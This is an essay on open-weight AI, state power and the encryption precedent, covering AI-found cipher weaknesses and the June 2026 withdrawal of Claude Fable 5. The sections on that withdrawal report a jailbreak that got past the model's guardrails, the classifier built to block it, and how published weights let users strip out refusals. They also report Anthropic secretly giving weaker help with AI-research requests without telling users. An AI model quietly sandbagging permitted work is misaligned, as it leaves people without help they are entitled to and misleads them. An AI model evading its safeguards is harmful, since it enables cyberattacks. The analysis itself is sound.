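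Governments found other ways to monitor people. Encryption hides what a message says but usually not who sent it, to whom and when. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the NSA was collecting this metadata on millions of Americans' phone calls. Governments also buy spyware, such as Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, to read messages on the phone itself. British law lets police demand a suspect's encryption key, and refusing can lead to prison. Citizens still gained a good deal from encryption, because hacking phones one at a time costs far more per person than reading everybody's unencrypted traffic, so governments have to choose their targets.

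A government can also put pressure on the companies that supply encryption. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that customers around the world had encrypted with keys Apple did not hold. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers instead of building a way in. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order, limited to British users. Britons who used free software to encrypt files before uploading them kept their protection, because it did not depend on Apple. Open-weight advocates prefer downloaded models to hosted ones for the same reason.

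### Why a bigger budget did not help

Encryption protected weak parties against strong ones because encrypting a message takes far less computation than breaking the encryption. A phone can scramble a message with a 128-bit key in a fraction of a second. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the possible keys, of which there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. A state with a thousand times as much computing power would still need about ten billion years.

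Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so the export controls concentrated on key length. Until 1996 companies could generally export only 40-bit encryption. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, another Berkeley graduate student, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked workstations. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. An attacker with enough money could therefore break short keys, but money is practically no help against a 128-bit key, so a citizen using one does not need to know how rich the adversary is.

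A model's usefulness, by contrast, grows with the compute behind it, so a state with a thousand times a citizen's hardware gets far more out of the same weights. The cypherpunks could give everyone the same program, including the NSA, and know that the NSA couldn't use its copy to read other people's mail, but giving everyone the same weights offers no such assurance. The encryption precedent therefore offers almost no support for the parity claim, which holds that what citizens can run is enough to matter against institutions.

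The history of PGP supports the independence claim, that a downloaded copy is free of outside control. Once people had PGP, neither Zimmermann nor the US government could take it away, and the same is true of weights on somebody's own machine. The comparison is imperfect because PGP fitted on a floppy disk and its source code fitted in a book, while a large open model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Fewer people keep copies of the weights, and most of them download from a few websites that a government can pressure. Authorities could probably slow the spread of weights more than they slowed PGP, although they would still struggle to reach copies abroad.

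The 1990s also showed that bans mainly restrict people who obey them. American companies shipped weakened products to foreign customers while criminals could download PGP for free. This export-grade encryption was still a risk in 2015, when researchers discovered that many websites and browsers supported it and that attackers could trick them into using it. A ban on an open-weight model would similarly stop a hospital or a university sooner than a criminal gang.

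But governments have a better reason to restrict some models than they had to restrict PGP. Encryption can hide a crime, whereas a capable model can help carry one out, for example by finding a flaw in a bank's software and writing a program to exploit it. Another difference is that Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, while no volunteer can build a frontier model that way.

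### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

The enormous numbers above apply only if attackers have no shortcut. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a public-key system efficiently would mean solving a particular mathematical problem efficiently. But nobody knows for certain how hard those problems are, as the security engineer Ryan Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026). AI models began to find shortcuts in 2026.

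The first results did not affect any system in use. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK and a reduced version of AES. HAWK is a candidate method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and AES is the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. The AES attack worked on seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, while the real 128-bit version uses ten. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, but checking a theoretical speed-up like the AES result takes much more expert attention.

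On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It said it was doing so because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name the systems or publish their methods.

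Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that the NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for includes the 256-bit elliptic curves that most phones and websites use to agree on keys, but not larger curves or RSA, an older public-key method. He concludes that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA preferred larger curves and long RSA keys even before this. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, sides more with Valsorda in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem that RSA probably depends on. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received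 a briefing, was more cautious. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

If Valsorda is right, the precedent is somewhat weaker for a time. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, as many as there are keys in the earlier example. Suppose a new method needed only 2^90. At 10^18 steps a second, one attack would take 39 years, but an agency with a thousand times the hardware would finish in two weeks, so budgets would matter again. The little that has leaked fits this pattern. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. Valsorda also suspects that few organisations could afford the attack now.

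The US standards agency published post-quantum encryption standards in 2024 after years of open review. Anyone can get the new methods through free software updates, which is a point in favour of the cypherpunks' approach. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027. But updates cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read later. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people would not care if someone read their shopping history by then. The risk is greater for a dissident whose old messages become readable in five years.

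The episode also shows how much the balance of knowledge has shifted since Clipper, when a single researcher found the flaw in a government system and told the public. In 2026, companies with unreleased models made the discoveries, and VandeHei writes that they spoke privately with the Trump administration in the summer, months before the public warning. Reuters reported in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and a right to see important findings first. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the NSA's request.

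The NSA breaks codes as well as defending them, so a first look could give it a period when only it can exploit a weakness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to make these decisions. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

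This time the government could make its request to three companies, whereas in the 1990s it had to pursue a program that was already on thousands of computers. Advocates of open weights can fairly cite this as evidence for the withdrawal claim, especially as Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A hosted model may refuse to help an honest cryptographer test a design, while with an open model the cryptographer would make that decision. But if an open model were good enough to find the same weaknesses, every criminal with enough compute could also use it to find them before most of the world had replaced its encryption. Zimmermann's release of PGP did not create that problem, because one person's use of it did not weaken anyone else's security.

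## Why governments endorsed open weights, 2023 to 2025

The US government spent much of the 1990s trying to stop strong encryption from spreading, but after its first thorough study of open weights, in 2024, it advised against restricting them. Other governments also supported open models, and advocates often cite their support. But a government's reasons matter more than its endorsement, because it may want open models for purposes unrelated to protecting citizens from governments.

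### How NTIA weighed the risks

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on powerful models with widely available weights. The work fell to NTIA, the department's telecoms agency, whose warning about a false impression of competition was discussed earlier. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

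The order covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. NTIA set the lower limit at 10 billion weights, but doubted that size was a good guide. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 had outperformed the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests.

NTIA counted only what it called marginal risks, the risks that open weights add to existing ones. A risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed models or other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, since nobody can take back weights already in circulation. If an open model and a hosted model will both write the same convincing scam email, the risk is real but gives no reason to restrict open weights in particular.

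NTIA applied the same tests to benefits, which poses a problem for the argument that open weights protect citizens against state and corporate power. NTIA would not credit open weights with a benefit, such as Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer, that people could get equally well through a hosted service.

NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than the internet already did. It found the added risk of hacking unclear. It was most confident that open image models had caused harm by making it much easier to produce sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented. But its main example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had 860 million weights, less than a tenth of the size limit, so restricting large models would not have affected it.

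NTIA acknowledged a serious weakness in its method. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so they may not find evidence that a model is too dangerous to release until people have downloaded it.

### What NTIA meant by power

AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy, and NTIA noted that a few firms tend to dominate markets for such goods. It compared the more than $7 billion that Meta was expected to spend on AI chips in 2024 with the $2.6 billion over six years that planners had requested for a national AI research resource. Meta's figure is about sixteen times the annual amount requested.

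NTIA expected open weights mainly to help businesses that build products on top of models, not to change the market for the most advanced models. If a start-up becomes a threat, an established company can cut off its access to a hosted model, but not to a model whose weights the start-up holds. NTIA wrote that easier market entry would help by "decentralizing the concentration of power", by which it meant the power of large companies over small ones.

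The NTIA report's passage on discrimination comes closest to the argument that open weights protect citizens from the state. Local governments, companies and charities were starting to use AI in decisions about housing, education and health care, and NTIA thought open weights would let civil rights groups test the models for bias. This would be a real but narrow check on officials, because it works only if the public body uses an open model. The protection comes from outsiders being able to inspect that model, whether or not citizens have their own AI.

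Some commenters went further in their submissions to NTIA. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, warned that broad regulation of open models could undermine democratic values. The Abundance Institute (2024) made a First Amendment argument and said that drawing a principled line between open and closed models was difficult, if not impossible. NTIA reported in one sentence that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected the sharing of weights, but it did not adopt the argument.

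### Why NTIA advised waiting

NTIA considered restricting open weights, actively promoting them, or monitoring their risks. Restriction might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states, but it would hinder safety research and push talent abroad. Other countries could also release similar models anyway. Promotion would please researchers and small firms but leave the government poorly prepared if the risks grew. NTIA chose monitoring, which meant collecting evidence, setting a threshold of concern for each risk, and acting if a model crossed one.

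Much of this plan depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials could test closed models to learn what open models might soon be able to do, and restrict the next one before its release. The measures NTIA kept in reserve included banning the distribution of a model's weights and letting the public use it only as a hosted service. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of these risks.

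NTIA said in the report that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It postponed the decision and reserved the right to impose the kind of control that advocates of open weights fear. Even so, advocates sometimes cite the report as if the US government had accepted their case.

### The competition authorities

In the same month, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a short statement on open weights. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, quoted the staff's conclusion that open-weight models could drive innovation, cut costs and give consumers more choice. They also mentioned the privacy people gain by running a model on their own devices. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank wary of new regulation, told the FTC that its existing powers over unfair and deceptive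 conduct were a better way to deal with open weights than new state laws.

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, put the argument more forcefully in a speech to start-up founders, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024). She warned that a model's owner could suddenly raise the price of access, and said that open weights free start-ups from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". This is the withdrawal claim applied to businesses. But Khan also gave two warnings that bear on whether open weights give lasting independence. Some companies are "open-first, closed-later", attracting developers with openness and then closing once they are dominant. Licence terms could also stop people from using a model to compete.

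Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had started earlier. In September 2023 it published a report on foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products, and in April 2024 it published an update. The CMA proposed that the market should keep a variety of business models, both open and closed. By April 2024 it had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few firms, among them Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, and it worried that companies controlling chips and data would shut out rivals. *White House on open source AI*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asked whether regulators such as the CMA had underestimated open models. NTIA's answer was that they had not, at least for the most advanced models.

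*Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) committed the European, British and American competition authorities to "fair, open, and competitive markets". That aim is much broader than open weights, and a regulator can pursue it with merger control or rules on fair dealing.

### Europe's exemption and the Paris statement

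The European Union supported open weights in law, through an exemption in its AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to businesses that build on the model. They are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, with details of the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Legislators said the exemption was meant to support research, innovation and growth in the European economy.

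The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, nearly four times the threshold. The exemption therefore favors smaller open models over the largest ones, which are the most likely to give citizens capabilities that match those of institutions.

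The same Act does protect people from the state, by banning social scoring and limiting how police may use live facial recognition in public. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover the banned uses. European legislators responded to worries about state power by restricting what the state could do with AI, and those restrictions would work equally well if every model were closed.

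In February 2025 about sixty countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", for narrower digital divides between countries and for less concentrated markets. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for reasons unrelated to open models. The statement is the weakest of the group as an endorsement of open weights, because its signatories did not commit to releasing weights or to protecting those who do.

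### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

The Trump administration was more direct. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that open models let start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider, let researchers run rigorous experiments, and suit businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside company. The state is therefore also a customer for open weights, a role that a later section examines. The plan also argues, more prominently than NTIA had, that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that America needs leading ones "founded on American values".

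Three days later China presented its own plan at a conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) called for cross-border open-source communities that would lower the cost of innovation, avoid duplicated investment and make AI more accessible. It promised to help poorer countries develop AI suited to their conditions while respecting national sovereignty. It also called for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology, a qualification that lets a government decide what is sensitive.

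| Policy | Grounds given | Protection of citizens from the state |
|---|---|---|
| CMA reports, 2023–24 | Competition | No |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Competition, research, national influence | Only through testing models for bias |
| FTC staff statement, 2024 | Competition, privacy | No |
| EU AI Act exemption, 2024 | Research, economic growth | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Competition, access for poorer countries | No |
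| White House plan, 2025 | Competition, research, national influence | No |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs plan, 2025 | Shared research, wider access | No |

None of the seven cites protection from the state as a reason to support open weights. NTIA's passage on bias comes closest, but it treats local governments as one kind of user among several.

### Do the endorsements confirm the argument?

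The government endorsements support part of the case for open weights. Officials under presidents from both parties concluded that a business is safer when its supplier cannot cut it off. The White House's point about sensitive data also supports the independence claim. NTIA considered risks as well as American gains, and it advised against restrictions even though it expected that rival states could use American models for military purposes and that nobody could take back the weights.

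The endorsements don't discuss protecting citizens from the state, but this is only weak evidence against the advocates, because few governments would publish a case for tools that help people resist them. Governments are more willing to promote such tools when they help people resist a foreign state. The United States, for example, has helped pay for Tor, free software that hides people's internet use from censors and police. NTIA similarly hoped that American models would promote human rights abroad. The endorsements therefore don't test the most ambitious version of the argument, that open weights protect citizens against their own government.

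There is good evidence that states expected to gain from open weights. NTIA wrote that developing countries with access to American open models might use models from "countries of concern" less, if at all. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the American plan as an attempt to win back countries that were turning to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for more control than a contract with a US provider would give them. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), the administration called for more open-sourcing even though some of its members worried that China was benefiting from American openness. China did not mention influence as a motive, but ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) interprets its plan as a sign that it wants to shape the world's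 rules for AI.

This explanation fits the White House and NTIA's chapter on geopolitics much better than it fits the competition authorities, which were mainly concerned with a few large companies, most of them American. The explanation also implies that if a government supports open weights because it expects influence, its support should weaken when a rival gets that influence instead.

Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026. US officials considered measures against these models that year. Hedlin still favours open weights, but mostly because the United States would otherwise cede the field to China.

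A model that Washington promotes to gain influence could be just as useful to an opposition newspaper, so a government's motives do not determine who benefits. But the motives do affect how long the government's support will last, which matters for the supply claim.

### What was left by late 2026

The FTC removed its statement from its website in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, two months after the White House endorsed open weights in similar language. The removal was probably part of a wider purge of posts from Khan's time at the agency. In January 2025, President Trump had already revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report, but the fact sheet in which NTIA (2024) recommended against restrictions was still online in June 2026.

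*America's AI Action Plan* formally survived, and in August 2026 its White House web page still had the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". That month, however, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). By 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models. The benefits it cited included lower AI costs across industries, which is again an economic argument, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

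China kept to its position. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a new plan, issued that July, which encourages countries to work together on building open-source communities that are "secure, and well-governed". Europe's exemption is the hardest to reverse because removing it would take new legislation, whereas the CMA's principles and the Paris statement were never binding.

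NTIA judged that the models available in mid-2024 added little danger, and it told officials to watch closed models for signs of what open ones would soon do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin). Officials also learned in 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. If the lag is similar for code-breaking, they would have less than a year from then to prepare for open models that could do the same.

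## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The order was the department's first use of export controls on particular AI models. Two years earlier, its telecoms agency had advised against restricting open weights. Advocates of open weights cite the episode to support the withdrawal claim, which is that a developer or a government can refuse, monitor, price or cut off access to a hosted model, but it is strong evidence for only part of that claim.

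### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong guardrails and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went to a few partners for defensive security work.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain.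 The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited rules covering civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Those rules name particular countries, such as China and Russia, and lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) said using them to restrict all foreigners was unprecedented.

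David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, gave a fuller explanation a day later. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, including one with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

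Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

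By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised to let the government test important new models and their guardrails before release, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and compute for joint research. It also promised to work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard.

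### Why an order about foreigners reached Americans

The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules count people as foreign nationals only if they are neither US citizens nor lawful US residents. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address suggests where a user is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither proves citizenship.

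Business customers made the problem harder. Many companies build a hosted model into their own products, so the developer receives requests from the company's software and may know nothing about that software's users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the restriction could cover internal tools and automated agents that passed data to the model. Anthropic also faced penalties for serving a foreigner, but the order set none for cutting off an American. Most companies given that choice on a Friday evening would probably have shut the service down too.

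An AI company could obey a similar order more narrowly if it already knew every user's nationality. That would require collecting passports or other proof of identity and recording who was behind each account. Americans would then be less likely to lose access by accident, but the government or the company could monitor them more easily.

It is also unclear whether the department had the power to issue the order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23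 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

The export rules also have an exception for software that has already spread widely. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it. A model whose weights anyone can download seems to fit the exception much better. Under the current rules, open weights may therefore have a legal advantage over a hosted model as well as a practical one.

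### Which powers the government and Anthropic used

The episode shows that a government can take a hosted model away from its own citizens in an evening. With one letter to Anthropic, the government removed a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials then chose who got Mythos 5 back first, and for four days federal agencies could use it while the public had neither model. But the government was trying to keep the models from foreigners, and Americans lost access as a side effect, so the episode doesn't show that the government wanted to cut off its own citizens.

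There is also good evidence of the power to refuse requests. After Fable 5 returned, a new classifier that Anthropic had designed while negotiating with the government blocked some routine work the earlier version would have done. Anthropic had also chosen at launch, before any official intervened, to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, such as building systems to train them. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still replied to such requests but gave less effective help, and that users would not be told. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic.

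Konwinski used this policy as his example of a company deciding what others may research. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised on 11 June, the day before the order, and promised to make the limits visible. The restriction itself stayed. The change still mattered to the people affected, because they could try another model if openly refused but might trust a deliberately weakened answer.

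The evidence about the power to watch comes from the launch terms, not the order. Anthropic began keeping everything users sent to the new models, and every response, for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this overrode existing contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to keep nothing, and customers could not opt out. Those contracts are a good example of what Brooks calls a parchment guarantee. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect and study jailbreaks. It later softened the rule, and according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible business customers can avoid the retention. None of this shows that anyone used the records against a customer. To show that hosted AI exposes citizens to surveillance, advocates would need a case in which a company or government searched people's conversations and acted on what it found.

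The evidence on pricing is weaker still. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, later extended to 12 July, and would then have to buy credits. But Anthropic had planned to require credits from 23 June even before the order, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported at launch. For developers, the price in September was still $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million received, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had also cut by 75% the charge for rereading material the model had already processed. A hosted provider can set its own prices, but a steep rise imposed on customers who could not easily leave would be a good test of the claim, and that did not happen here.

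### What people with downloaded weights would have kept

An open-weight model running on a user's own hardware would have kept working after 10 p.m. on 12 June. One such model was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Anthropic tested it on the tasks in Amazon's report, it found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anyone with a downloaded copy could therefore still do the work that had led to the order.

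They lacked Fable 5's other abilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch, says the model came top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, and led tests of coding, office work and scientific research. A person with Kimi K2.7 could continue whatever they had been doing on 8 June, but could not use the better model that had just appeared. One version of Kimi K2.7 had about a trillion weights and needed so much hardware that most individuals would have had to rent machines to run it.

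Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 on 13 June under a licence with very few conditions. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, treat both releases as responses to the order. The order plausibly shaped the marketing, since Z.ai advertised access without borders, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes too long to train for the order to have prompted its development. The order gave people a new reason to want open models that developers were already building.

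Suppose instead that Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June. People who had downloaded them would still have had the model on 12 June, whatever Lutnick ordered. But they could also have left out the separate classifiers and removed the trained refusals. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, everyone with enough hardware would soon have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The government could then not have kept those abilities from criminals. Asawa and Gonzalez described this conflict between preventing misuse and spreading power.

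### How much rival services helped

Most people who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was easier than downloading a model. Developers could often move their work without buying any chips, though Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their contracts and data rules first. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as threats, because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. The immediate loss was therefore only the advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model.

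That difference was probably small for somebody drafting letters, but it mattered more to people defending computer systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that about 100 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken "the best models away from defenders".

Competition can also restrain a company that treats its users badly. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits within about two days of the launch, when unhappy developers could switch to OpenAI or Google. The public outcry may have mattered more than any lost sales, but a company with no rivals would have had less reason to respond to it.

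Competition between AI companies protects citizens much less when the same government has power over all of them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the US government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming permanent. Until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the American public could use neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest leading model. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July.

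In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had never needed approval: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions rested with the companies. But S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would be unwise to treat such a request as optional.

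So rival hosted services protected people well against Anthropic, and fairly well against an order that named only Anthropic. They could not protect people from a policy covering every frontier model in the country, and that is where open weights add the most protection. A service based abroad might help until the government blocked it, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised one of its models as free of export-control risk.

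Andrew Ng, who once worked at Google Brain and sits on Amazon's board, argues in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) that Anthropic and the government had both shown their power over access, giving other countries more reason to invest in open source. He adds that training frontier models is not easy and that he doesn't yet know how well those countries will do. The order made the demand for independence more obvious, but it did not ensure that anyone would keep supplying capable weights.

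### The case for being able to withdraw a model

The government's best argument is that officials can withdraw a dangerous model only if somebody hosts it. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. If he was right, hosting let the government stop the danger within hours and let Anthropic install a fix for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer could publish a safer version, but criminals could keep the old one.

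Some of the order's sharpest critics accept this argument. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary that denies there was any jailbreak, says the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to demand that a company take such a model offline. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company has long argued that developers lose control of a frontier model once they publish its weights. In late July, it was the only major American lab that had not signed an industry letter defending open weights.

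It is much more doubtful that this model was dangerous enough to withdraw. Anthropic's tests suggest it was not, though the company had a strong interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending computers normally ask. But Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. Tom's Hardware relays a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

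A law could require officials to give reasons, meet a standard of evidence and let the company appeal quickly. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write one. It would make a hasty or vindictive order harder to issue. It would do less for citizens who also fear the legislature and the courts, so they would still have reason to keep a copy of an open model.

The power to withdraw a model is also less useful when open models can do the same things. Switching off Fable 5 left the abilities in Amazon's report available, because Kimi K2.7 already had them. It could keep only Fable 5's more advanced abilities out of reach, and only until open models caught up. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of that lag is right, even a justified withdrawal would give defenders only about half a year to repair their systems.

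## Kimi K3: who can run a frontier-size open model, and how near it comes

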